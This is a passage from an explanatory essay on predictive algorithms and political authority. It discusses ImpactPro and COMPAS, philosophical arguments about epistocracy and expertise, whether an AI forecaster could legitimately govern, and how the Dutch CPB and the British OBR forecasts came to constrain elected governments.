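| ImpactPro | Finding patients at medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a programme for high-risk patients |

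The target usually stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Courts want to prevent crime, but their data cover only the crimes the authorities know about. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are more likely to be re-arrested for the same behaviour, and a model that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate them as more dangerous.

ImpactPro has a similar problem, because people with poor access to healthcare cost less than their illnesses would suggest. Of two equally sick patients, one might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 next year, while the other lives far from a clinic and costs $7,000. If a model forecast both figures perfectly, the first patient would be the one offered extra help. Better accuracy can't correct this, because the cost forecasts are already correct.

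This mismatch is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise. The others are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that a system's training data may come from a different population from the one it is used on, that individual lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people can't effectively challenge the results, and that they may learn to game the system.

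The objection about unequal errors shows how a well-calibrated score can leave a choice of values open. Suppose a score gives every defendant either a 60% or a 20% chance of re-arrest, both figures are correct in each of two groups of 100 people, and a judge detains everyone who scores 60%. In the first group, 75 people score 60% and 25 score 20%, so 50 would be re-arrested if released. The judge detains 30 of the other 50, or 60% of those who would not have been re-arrested. In the second group, 25 people score 60% and 75 score 20%, so 30 would be re-arrested. The judge detains only 10 of the other 70, or 14%. As long as the groups' re-arrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no calibrated score can give both groups the same rate of this error and also the same rate of the opposite error, releasing people who go on to be re-arrested, so somebody has to decide which kind of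 equality matters most.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems, but in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was only partial, and some of it came from a similar system or from their own analysis. The result shows that these faults are widespread among systems that affect people's liberty, health and families. We can't infer from it how common they are among the other 39 systems, because Wang and colleagues drew the objections from past controversies and chose the eight systems for their importance.

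### Is human judgement any better?

A judge who sets bail without software faces several of the same objections. She too must guess what a defendant will do, knows about arrests but not undetected crimes, and may be misled by a defendant's clothes or a rehearsed apology. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that people often decide without stating a goal. Written rules are also flawed, because officials rarely test them and interest groups lobby for their own members to qualify. The studies that followed Meehl's also found that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as professionals. Showing that an algorithm is flawed therefore doesn't show that a court or hospital would do better without it.

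The algorithm even has an advantage in the choice of target, because somebody has to write the target down. Researchers could compare cost with need and discover that ImpactPro used cost as a stand-in for need. The same mistake would be much harder to find in a hundred nurses' private impressions of who needed help. Wang and colleagues themselves say that formal systems can make discrimination more visible.

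But a written target applies to everyone, so any mistake in it does too, whereas a hundred judges will make different mistakes. A defendant can also ask a judge to consider something that isn't on any form. According to Wang and colleagues, Dutch authorities using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of them because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge. Public agencies may also not realize that when they buy a prediction system, they are letting its developer make policy. For example, courts across the United States use COMPAS, although a private company chose what it predicts.

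Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them by answering a list of 27 questions. They ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than of a court, because less is at stake. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and suggest alternatives such as simpler formulas or a lottery among qualified applicants for college places. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable when the decision could put someone in jail and that person can't choose another court. It would be fairer still if the judges and officials whom the system replaces also had to answer the questions that apply to them, starting with what they are trying to achieve.

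## Does knowing better give a right to decide?

Suppose the city had a forecaster with none of the faults described so far. It accurately predicts the river and the effects of each option, and it even weighs new housing against flood risk correctly. The councillor's fourth step is to conclude that this forecaster may decide for everyone else. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy", a word that also covers milder systems in which more knowledgeable people get extra votes.

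### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to navigate, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. The navigator is partly a forecaster, since he has to study the seasons, the sky and the winds. The comparison works better for steering the ship than for choosing its destination, because knowledge of the winds can't settle where the ship should go, though Plato thought that philosophers could know this too.

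John Stuart Mill proposed a milder system in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), in which most adults, including women, would have a vote and educated people would have more than one. He accepted occupation as rough evidence of ability, and he suggested voluntary examinations so that poor people could earn extra votes too. But he insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

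The best-known recent defence of restricting the vote to competent people is the philosopher Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). Brennan imagines three juries that find a defendant guilty. One paid no attention to the trial, one relied on conspiracy theories, and one convicted the man because he was a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. From this he draws his competence principle, that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects drastically, through a decision made incompetently or unreasonably. Voters also make high-stakes decisions that others can't escape, so he would let people vote only if they passed an exam on basic social science and the candidates. He claims only that this would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

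Under Brennan's principle, a good track record doesn't excuse a careless decision. He considers a jury that decides one case carelessly and all its others well. The defendant in the careless case can object that the other trials have nothing to do with him, and Brennan finds this objection decisive. Ten years of good forecasts therefore wouldn't justify a careless evacuation order. A careful order could be justified even if no flood followed, because the principle concerns how a decision was reached, not how it turned out.

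### The expert/boss fallacy

David Estlund, whose question about what makes someone boss has already come up, breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that political questions have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. He even grants that democracy seems odd at first, since nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient. But he calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". He points out that doctors get their right to treat a patient mainly from the patient's consent, not from their own skill.

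*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives an example closer to forecasting. Suppose you have an excellent record as an investor and care about a friend who wastes money and loves risky shares. You would manage your friend's savings much better than your friend does, but that gives you no right to take them over.

Someone could try to repair the argument by adding the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund tested this premise in a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. If it were true, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was correct. Atheists would have to obey laws based on Catholic doctrine despite having sensible grounds to doubt it.

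Estlund himself holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken point of view can qualify, but a crazy or vicious one can't, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. Estlund leaves the exact boundary of "qualified" open, so the requirement is hard to apply to disputed cases. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports that critics doubt that anyone can draw that boundary in a principled way.

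Even with this requirement, Estlund thinks it matters whether governments make good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, the city could choose its flood plan by tossing a coin, since no one would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent still shouldn't unlock the cell, because a fair trial has moral force even when the verdict is wrong. It would lose that force if trials were no better than chance at finding the truth. Likewise, he thinks democratic decisions bind people because democracy does better than chance and, among the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept, is the best at finding good answers. On this account, the council can have authority over the city without being wiser than the forecaster.

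### Does a public record answer the doubt?

Estlund expected reasonable people to reject rule by the educated because education may go along with some hidden trait that does more harm than the extra knowledge does good. He first raised this objection against Mill's plural voting. In Cato Unbound, he raised it in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, whose research had allowed for race, class, gender and religion. People now know to check for those factors, Estlund wrote, but there may be others that nobody has noticed. His argument requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such biases, and he didn't claim that they exist.

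A publicly scored record deals with part of this worry. It shows how the forecaster has performed, which is more direct evidence of good judgement than a degree. If forecasters underrate the danger in poor districts, floods there will follow their 10% forecasts more than 10% of the time, and anyone can discover this by scoring each district separately, without knowing what caused the bias. After ten years of nightly forecasts, a reasonable resident could hardly maintain that the city's forecaster has no skill at predicting the next day's river level. Estlund conjectures that no ranking of citizens by political knowledge could pass his test, but a ranking of forecasters by their accuracy about water levels might.

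Accuracy scores don't show how a forecaster would use power, which is what matters most to the people it would govern. Suppose two forecasters publish identical probabilities every night. If they were in charge of evacuations, one would empty every district at 20%, and the other would empty the riverside villas at 10% and the apartment blocks at 40%. Their Brier scores are the same, so people in the apartments can't tell from the record which one the city has hired.

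### Replies to Estlund

Brennan says he doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy because he never argues that experts should be bosses. He argues that incompetent people should *not* be, and leaves open who should. He compares his voting exam to a driving test, which keeps bad drivers off the road without giving good drivers power over anyone.

The comparison is less convincing for voting. If 400 of 1,000 voters fail the exam, the government still rules all 1,000, but each of the other 600 has 1/600 of the voting power instead of 1/1,000. The 600 gained this extra power by showing that they know more, so the 400 can fairly ask Estlund's question. Brennan accepts that reasonable people could reject any such exam, but answers that universal suffrage is the greater injustice. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision,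 and argues that parties should make the voters' task easier by being politically sound.

Brennan discusses the problem that his exam might fail competent voters. Sally, for example, knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her sister is clever and reasonable, so she votes the way her sister would. A councillor who can't model a river but relies on a forecaster with a proven record is in the same position. By Brennan's standard, a good forecaster can make the council more fit to decide, which is a reason to leave the decision with the council. His argument might disqualify a councillor who ignores every flood forecast, but it wouldn't justify replacing that councillor with the forecaster.

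Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection doesn't defeat every kind of argument for epistocracy. He agrees that greater expertise doesn't always justify greater authority, but his reason is that the way a group decides can change its options. Suppose residents will lend boats and check on elderly neighbours if the council decides on evacuations after an open meeting, but will do only what the law requires if a forecaster gives the orders. The council might then choose between plans that would get 95% or 85% of people out, and the forecaster between plans that would get 80% or 70% out. Even if the council chose its worse plan and the forecaster chose its better one, the council would get more people out. This reply needs evidence about how people respond to each kind of authority, rather than a theory about which points of view are qualified, and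 the evidence could favour the forecaster in some cities.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority looks more promising for the councillor. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority exists to serve the people under it. The central test, his "normal justification thesis", is whether people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting someone's instructions as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, notes a further condition, that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would say this is true of escaping a flood but not of choosing a spouse.

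A track record seems to be what the test requires. The careful forecaster in the earlier example gave a 40% chance of a flood on 25 evenings out of 1,000, including all ten that came before a flood. Suppose a family that watches the river for itself leaves on 40 evenings and escapes six of the ten floods. If it left whenever the forecaster gave a 40% chance, it would leave on only 25 evenings and escape all ten. The family would do better, by its own standards, if it followed the forecaster.

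The philosopher Stephen Darwall has a counterexample to Raz's test. If you would save for retirement more sensibly by doing whatever a financial expert told you, you would be wise to follow her, but she would still have no right to your obedience, and you wouldn't wrong her by ignoring her. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says that Raz's test offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For Darwall, a right to give orders has to come from a relationship in which people can hold one another to account, and superior knowledge doesn't create such a relationship.

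Raz replied that the expert doesn't pass his test. Once she has named the best pension fund and you believe her, you know as much as she does about which fund to choose, so an order would add nothing to her advice. This is a problem for the councillor, because when a trusted forecaster publishes a 40% chance of a flood, every household that believes the forecast has the same figure. A good record makes people readier to believe a forecast, and so reduces their need for an order.

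Raz thought that expertise could still support authority when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. Suppose 1,000 households have to escape over a bridge that carries 250 cars an hour. Getting them all across takes four hours, and the households nearest the water should go first. A family on higher ground may know the chance of a flood as well as the forecaster does, but it still has good reason to obey an order to wait until ten o'clock, because the evacuation works only if everybody follows the same plan. Much of the family's reason to obey comes from this need for a single plan, so a fire chief who had never made a forecast could give the order if people were going to follow the chief.

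Peter defends a larger role for expertise. She argues against Darwall that people can be accountable to the truth as well as to each other, since we blame someone who ignores plain evidence. But she agrees that good advice isn't yet an order, and she adds the philosopher David Enoch's condition that an order must "trigger" a reason people already had. Drivers always have a reason to stop if someone starts to cross the road, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb triggers it. Similarly, a rule about which side of the road to use triggers the reason drivers already had to coordinate. Peter thinks an authority that has genuine expertise, or defers to it, and gives orders that trigger such reasons needs nothing else to be legitimate. Getting things right by luck isn't enough, so a flight attendant who panics and shouts random instructions has no legitimate authority over the passengers, even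 if the instructions happen to empty a burning plane.

Peter also thinks expertise can settle few political questions. Abortion, climate change and social services involve facts and values that reasonable people dispute. When people have good grounds to contest the experts' claims, authority has to come from procedures that make them accountable to each other. Her view gives the council duties as well as rights, because it would weaken its own legitimacy if it disregarded reliable flood forecasts when approving new houses.

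Another objection is that Raz's test permits too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz's criticism that the test doesn't rule out a rational and expert dictator. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz argues that the test fails to explain when a democratic authority is legitimate.

### Who can recognize the expert?

Viehoff rejects epistocracy without relying on Estlund's requirement. He starts from Raz's idea that an expert's authority makes up for other people's mistakes, and points out that this works only if they can tell who the expert is. Suppose a family would make the right choice 70% of the time on its own, and the real expert is right 90% of the time. If following the wrong person always led to the wrong choice, the family would have to pick the real expert more than about 78% of the time to gain anything (0.7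 ÷ 0.9). Viehoff concludes that people must be better at recognizing experts than at judging the question itself. That is a little too strong, because false experts are sometimes right. If they are right half the time, the family gains as long as it picks the real expert more than 50% of the time, though a family that is hopeless at choosing experts still gains nothing.

Political authority also requires what Viehoff calls convergence. Most members of a community must have reason to obey the *same* expert, because a government has to settle questions for the whole community.

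Track records help with both conditions in some fields. People who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and patients who disagree about medicine can agree on which doctor cures more people. Viehoff argues that moral questions are different, because we can judge someone's past moral decisions only by our own considered opinion. Someone who puts safety first will trust the judgement of a planner who refused to build by the river, while someone who puts housing first will trust a planner who approved the homes. Each can sensibly follow the planner they trust, but they will choose different ones, so neither planner gains authority over the city. Viehoff thinks political authority always requires this kind of moral expertise, since laws oblige parents to educate their children rather than just advising those who want to on how to do it.

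Residents who disagree about other things can all see whether the river has flooded, so they can recognize the same forecaster as reliable. A scored record therefore meets both of Viehoff's conditions, but only for questions that events can settle, and answering those leaves the moral choice open. Viehoff does allow for a limited authority that such a record could support. If citizens have decided democratically that everyone must help to limit an infectious disease, and the best way to do that is to obey the government's chief scientist, they may have a duty to obey. Thomas Christiano similarly proposes that citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means.

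People might also obey an expert because of an outward sign, such as the title "superforecaster" or the name of a famous AI system, without checking the expertise behind it. Viehoff warns that such signs become unreliable in politics, because authority brings rewards and people who want those rewards will acquire the sign without the skill. People who follow a sign without knowing why it was once reliable won't notice when it stops being reliable. A public track record protects against this only if someone keeps checking it.

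Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from elsewhere. The city can have good reason to appoint its most accurate forecaster as head of flood warnings. Residents would then have to obey the office, which the council created, and they would have the same duty if the council had appointed someone less able. The forecaster doesn't deserve the job as a reward, either. Viehoff asks why respecting experts should mean obeying them rather than, for example, giving them trophies.

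### When the forecaster is a machine

If the forecaster is an AI system, it may not be able to hold authority at all. *The Nature of Authority* argues that only personal, rationally competent beings can give authoritative instructions. On Darwall's theory, the problem is accountability. An official who empties a hospital for no good reason can owe the patients an apology, pay damages or lose her career. The city can correct an AI system or switch it off, but that doesn't make the system accountable to the patients, even if it fluently explains what went wrong. An AI system also isn't a citizen. It doesn't vote or have to live under the rules it makes. But a foreign consultant isn't a citizen either, and the city can still hire her and hold her to a contract. So a machine's lack of citizenship is a reason not to let it rule, but not a reason to avoid using its forecasts.

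If a machine can't hold authority, whatever authority its decisions have must belong to people, and it may be unclear which people. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automating a decision often gives new power to outsiders whom nobody has authorized, such as the company behind the COMPAS risk scores. More accurate scores wouldn't remove that objection, since accuracy concerns how well someone uses power, not who is entitled to it. Public acceptance doesn't remove it either. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people tend to stop questioning systems they use every day and to think of computers as objective.

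Their preferred remedy is democratic authorization, which doesn't require the public to make technical decisions. For example, legislatures allow insurance companies to operate and forbid them to discriminate, but let them set each customer's premium. A city council could likewise decide what a flood system may do and within what limits, while engineers choose the model.

Lazar adds that authorization has to be visible. Under his "publicity requirement", reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them is doing so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. The next day a stranger, who really is a constable but can't prove it, orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. He concludes that a secret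 appointment doesn't create authority, even if everyone agreed to hold the lottery.

The publicity requirement obliges a city to show which rules its AI system applies, what evidence the system uses, how easily a small change in the data would reverse the result, and who authorized each part of the process. The city doesn't have to explain every number inside the model. Lazar uses Australia's "Robodebt" scheme as an example of what such explanations can reveal. The scheme automatically sent debt notices to thousands of people on benefits, and it calculated the debts by averaging their incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

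One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Most people would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can verify the treatment, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share the goal of recovery. These conditions often don't hold when someone exercises power over others. If a judge jails a defendant because of a predicted crime, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed it.

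By these standards, the city can tolerate an opaque model for predicting the river, since it can check the forecast every night, but not for deciding who must leave. Residents need to know what chance of flooding counts as too high and who chose that figure, and they can't learn either from a record of accurate river forecasts.

### Can better results outweigh procedure?

Instrumentalists think this puts procedure ahead of people's lives. In their view, which the philosopher Richard Arneson defends, nobody has a basic right to a share of power, and the best political system is whichever produces the best results. Estlund, as Brennan quotes him, accepts that turning the right issues over to the right experts would bring "more justice and prosperity", but he finds the choice of experts hard to justify publicly. An instrumentalist could reply that this difficulty would be little comfort to families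 in Kerr County, where accurate warnings didn't lead to an evacuation in time.

Lazar rejects instrumentalism but admits that a sufficiently good result can make undemocratic power permissible, provided no less objectionable method would achieve something comparably valuable. Suppose 30 people would die over several decades under the council's present system, and 10 would die if the forecaster took control. If the council kept control but ordered evacuations automatically at a threshold it had chosen, 12 might die. Handing control to the forecaster would save 20 lives compared with the present system, but only two compared with automatic evacuations. Some people would still think saving two lives justifies giving up self-government, and Lazar's theory provides no way to weigh one against the other.

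Lazar also says that even a wise and kindly dictator's subjects have good reason to overthrow him, just because he is a dictator. That may be a reason, but it might not be a sufficient one if his replacement would let their houses flood. Lazar's claim that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run would be a more direct answer to the instrumentalist, but he offers little evidence for it.

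The councillor has a more basic problem with the instrumentalist argument, which depends on how well the forecaster would *govern*. Ten years of accurate forecasts are evidence of how well it forecasts, but it has never ordered an evacuation, dealt with a family that refused to leave or decided when people could go home. To justify giving it power on the basis of results, the city would have to compare evacuations under each arrangement, including deaths on the road and how many people obeyed. The comparison might well favour automatic orders for flash floods, when an hour's delay can kill and almost everyone wants the same thing. It would be much harder to make for houses on the water meadow, because residents disagree about what counts as a better result.

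## How did economic forecasts come to constrain elected governments?

Official economic forecasts already limit what Dutch parties promise before elections and how much British chancellors spend, although no democracy lets forecasters set its taxes. The forecasts gained this influence despite a rather poor record of accuracy.

### Tinbergen and his critics

In 1936 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had trained as a physicist, built the first statistical model of a whole national economy. About two dozen equations linked quantities such as wages, prices, exports and employment in the Netherlands, and Tinbergen estimated the strength of each link from past data. He could change one quantity, follow the effects through the other equations and compare remedies for unemployment. Of these, he favoured devaluing the guilder. The League of Nations then hired him to test theories of boom and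 slump in the same way, and published his results in 1939.

John Maynard Keynes wrote a scathing review of Tinbergen's first volume that year. He argued that the method could measure the influence of each cause only if the economist had already listed all the important ones, and that some of these, such as business confidence, couldn't be measured reliably. He also objected that it assumed conditions stayed the same, so that links estimated in one decade would hold in the next. Because the method required many choices, Keynes doubted that seventy economists working separately on the same statistics would reach the same answer. In a later comment he praised Tinbergen's honesty but called the method "statistical alchemy". Tinbergen replied that economists could test for some of these problems, for example by checking whether the same links held in other periods and countries.

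Governments sided with Tinbergen. In 1945 he became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, now known as the CPB, and in 1969 he shared the first Nobel prize in economics. By then, governments and central banks in several countries were using much larger models than his.

The large models soon did badly in a simple test. In 1972 the American economist Charles Nelson examined one that the Federal Reserve had built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania. He compared it with formulas that forecast each quantity, such as unemployment, only from its own past values. The large model fitted the data used to build it more closely than the formulas did, but on later data the formulas were more accurate for most of the quantities. This was despite Nelson giving the large model the true values of outside factors that a real forecaster would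 have had to guess.

In 1976 another American economist, Robert Lucas, raised a deeper objection. He accepted that the models might forecast well in the short term, but argued that they couldn't show what would happen under a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a special case of the gap between prediction and causal effect.

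Suppose firms hire more people only when prices rise faster than everyone expected. Unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. For twenty years inflation has averaged 2%, with random ups and downs, so people always expect 2%.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, ordinary year | 2% | 2% | 5% |
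| Old policy, year of high inflation | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| New policy, first year | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| New policy, later years | 4% | 4% | 5% |

An economist who studies twenty years of data might find that unemployment was always 5% when inflation was 2%, and a point lower when inflation was 4%. The pattern is accurate as long as nobody uses it to make policy. A government that relies on it might aim for 4% inflation every year. Unemployment will fall at first, but it will return to 5% once people expect 4% inflation, leaving the country with higher inflation.

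### Why governments kept their models

Neither paper ended the models' official role. In 1975, between the two papers, the British Parliament required the Treasury to maintain a model of the economy and to publish forecasts from it at least twice a year.

Nelson's formulas could forecast next quarter's unemployment, but they couldn't estimate how much a higher sales tax would raise, because they didn't include tax rates. A budget needs such estimates, and they have to be consistent with one another, so that the wages used to estimate income tax match those used to estimate the cost of benefits. Lucas's objection applied to using models to estimate the effects of policy changes, but it matters much less for a one-penny rise in petrol tax than for a new monetary policy. Economists responded by building models in which people's expectations change with the policy.

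A government that abandoned its model would still have to assume a growth rate to plan its spending, and would be tempted to choose a convenient one. In 1993 the Dutch economist Wiemer Salverda titled an article on Tinbergen's old bureau "The planning bureau paradox: less authority and more influence".

### Costing promises in the Netherlands

The CPB's influence is greatest before elections. In 1986 the three largest Dutch parties, the Labour Party (PvdA), the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the liberal VVD, submitted their manifestos to the bureau for analysis. By 2017 eleven parties were doing so, according to *Van woord tot akkoord*, Bolhuis's (2018) doctoral thesis on the practice.

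The bureau starts with a baseline forecast for the next government's term, assuming policies stay the same. Each party then turns its promises into specific measures, such as a tax rate or a benefit level. The bureau estimates how each party's whole package would change public finances, household incomes and employment relative to the baseline. Parties see provisional results and can change their measures before the bureau publishes the final results for all parties together.

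The CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), for example, projected that the baseline deficit would rise to 3.6% of GDP by 2028 and that most parties' plans would limit it to around 3%. The bureau advises readers to pay more attention to the differences between parties than to the exact results, because the main uncertainty is how the economy will develop, whoever governs. Figures collected by Bolhuis support this. Between the bureau's analyses of the 2002 manifestos and of the coalition agreement that followed, the baseline surplus for the end of the term fell from 1.2% of GDP to 0.3%. That change is larger than the improvement most parties offered in 2023. But a worse baseline affects every party's figures in much the same way, so a comparison between parties can still be accurate when the forecast for each party is badly wrong.

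The comparison also makes it harder for parties to cheat. Suppose the economy is worth €1,000 billion and the government collects 40% of it in taxes. A party that assumes growth of 2.5% a year instead of 1.5% can promise about €17 billion more in spending in the fourth year without raising taxes. If parties could choose their own growth rates, the most optimistic party would seem to have the best programme. A common baseline removes this advantage. It also shows voters what a promised tax cut might mean for health or education, a benefit that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* emphasized, according to DutchNews' *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023).

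From 1986 to 2017, parties that hoped to govern almost always submitted their manifestos to the bureau for analysis. Among the parties that entered coalition talks after elections with such an analysis, Bolhuis lists only one that hadn't submitted its manifesto, the LPF in 2002. The common figures don't seem to have made the talks much shorter, though. Talks lasted 98 days on average after elections with an analysis, and 104 days after the ten elections since 1956 without one.

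### Writing a manifesto for the model

Since parties know how the bureau will judge their plans, they can design measures that do well in its analysis. In 2023 Volt had the lowest projected deficit, at 2.2% of GDP. The CPB attributed this largely to Volt's plan to stop letting people deduct pension contributions from their taxable income. Workers would pay more tax now and less when they retired, so the change moved revenue from later decades into the four years that the headline figures covered. Five other parties also planned to limit tax relief on pension saving. They may have had good reasons unrelated to the model, but the policy also improved their four-year figures.

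The bureau also assumes that every reform can be completed within four years, though it warns that some cannot. An unworkable tax reform therefore gets as much credit as a practical one. Policy reversals are harder to interpret. On 27 August 2012, the day newspapers covered the bureau's results, the news site NU.nl reported that the Socialist Party would raise the state pension age after all. The party may have changed its programme to suit the model, or the analysis may have forced it to admit what its promises would cost, which supporters of the system would consider a success.

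By 2023 many parties no longer wanted the bureau to analyse their manifestos. The Socialist Party's leader, Lilian Marijnissen, said she didn't want a tug of war over a percentage point of growth. The Party for the Animals objected that "Not everything of value can be expressed in money." Pieter Omtzigt, who soon afterwards founded the party NSC, had long complained that the bureau was too dominant in politics. DutchNews' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* lists seven parties that declined the analysis, including NSC, the farmers' party BBB and Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, and reports that critics called the bureau's models "neo liberal".

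Refusing to submit their 2023 manifestos did the PVV, NSC and BBB no obvious harm. The PVV won the election, and in 2024 the three parties formed a government with the VVD. The bureau analysed manifestos again before the October 2025 election, in which the PVV fell from 37 seats to 26. D66, a liberal party that had been submitting its programme since 1989, narrowly came first and later formed a minority government with the CDA and the VVD. Voters had plenty of other reasons to change their minds, so neither election shows how much they care about the bureau's figures. Together, though, the elections do show that the bureau's power over manifestos depends on the parties' consent.

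### How a British forecast becomes "headroom"

British ministers can't easily opt out of independent forecasts. Until 2010 the Treasury produced the official forecasts and the chancellor, the British finance minister, signed them off. Critics suspected the Treasury of adjusting them to suit ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over in 2010. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, notes that only two other independent fiscal bodies, the Dutch CPB and its Belgian counterpart, produce their government's official forecast. An Act of 2011 requires the OBR to publish forecasts twice a year, to judge whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal rules, and to assess how accurate its past forecasts were.

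The Treasury writes the rules. The main one at present is that the current budget must be in surplus in the financial year 2029–30, meaning that revenue must cover day-to-day spending, so that the government borrows only to invest. "Headroom" is the amount by which the OBR expects the government to meet this rule:

headroom = forecast revenue − forecast day-to-day spending.

Headroom is a small difference between two very large numbers. If revenue is £1,400 billion and spending is £1,390 billion, headroom is £10 billion. If revenue turns out 1% lower, at £1,386 billion, the surplus becomes a £4 billion deficit.

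Rachel Reeves left herself little headroom against her fiscal rule in her first Budget, in October 2024. Tom Josephs of the Office for Budget Responsibility told MPs that she would break the rule if the effective interest rate on government debt was 0.3 percentage points higher than forecast, as City AM reports in *Government ‘would breach fiscal rules with minor rate rise’*.

### Fourteen billion pounds in March 2025

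By the following spring, higher borrowing costs and weaker growth had used up the headroom. In the Spring Statement of March 2025, Reeves announced £14 billion of measures to restore it to £9.9 billion, so the forecast without them must have shown a deficit of about £4 billion. About a third of the £14 billion came from cuts to disability and sickness benefits. Ministers had announced these reforms eight days earlier, and Reeves added further cuts when the OBR estimated that the reforms would save less than the government had said. The Week's *Does the OBR have too much power?* quotes a *Daily Mail* columnist who wrote that a "once-gentle advisory organisation" had become the "puppet master". Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, told MPs that so small a buffer left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the forecast, according to City AM's *OBR chair*.

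But Parliament still made the final decision. In July, after a revolt by Labour MPs, the government dropped its plan to tighten the rules for Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit. The OBR's next forecast no longer included the savings, and Reeves had to find the money elsewhere.

In November 2025 the OBR also lowered its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, which took about £16 billion off expected revenue in 2029–30. Reeves raised taxes by about £26 billion and more than doubled her headroom. On 26 November, before she could announce any of this, the OBR's whole report appeared online by mistake because its website was badly configured. *Early OBR reports downgrades UK growth outlook as fiscal headroom doubles* (Brusnahan, 2025) called this an "unprecedented leak". Hughes resigned five days later over the leak, not the forecast. The OBR's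 own investigation, which a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), found that the failure had inflicted "heavy damage on the OBR's reputation".

Two days after the Budget, the OBR revealed that by 31 October its forecast had shown headroom of £4.2 billion before any new measures. Reeves had spent early November preparing the public for tax rises by talking about weak productivity, and her opponents accused her of misleading people. Her defenders replied that £4.2 billion was too little and she was right to want a larger buffer. If so, the tax rises were partly her own choice, although the forecast made them easier to present as necessary.

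The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR in December 2025 and published its report, *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), on 23 September 2026. The MPs rejected any fundamental reform and blamed chancellors for running "razor-thin margins", but asked the OBR for an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules. By then, the economist Jonathan Haskel had replaced Hughes as chair of the OBR. At the end of October, John Healey, chancellor in Andy Burnham's new government, presented a Budget in which headroom fell by more than £8 billion after the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and interest rates. The table combines these figures from City AM and The Week with later ones from Ross Martin's *spring forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026) and Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026).

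| OBR forecast | Headroom in 2029–30 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | about £10 billion |
| March 2025 | £9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | £21.7 billion |
| March 2026 | £23.6 billion |
| October 2026 | £15 billion |

### How much is headroom worth?

The OBR has never claimed to be accurate to within £10 billion. It judges the government to be on course to meet a rule if it estimates the chance of success at above 50%, and it publishes that estimate. *Economic and fiscal outlook November 2025* (2025) put the chance at 59% for the main rule, up from 54% in March.

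These percentages show how large the OBR expects its errors to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 54% chance with headroom of £9.9 billion implies a standard deviation of nearly £100 billion. The November figures imply about £95 billion. The actual result would miss the forecast by more than one standard deviation about one time in three. In March 2025 the government was adjusting its policies to a margin about a tenth of that standard deviation.

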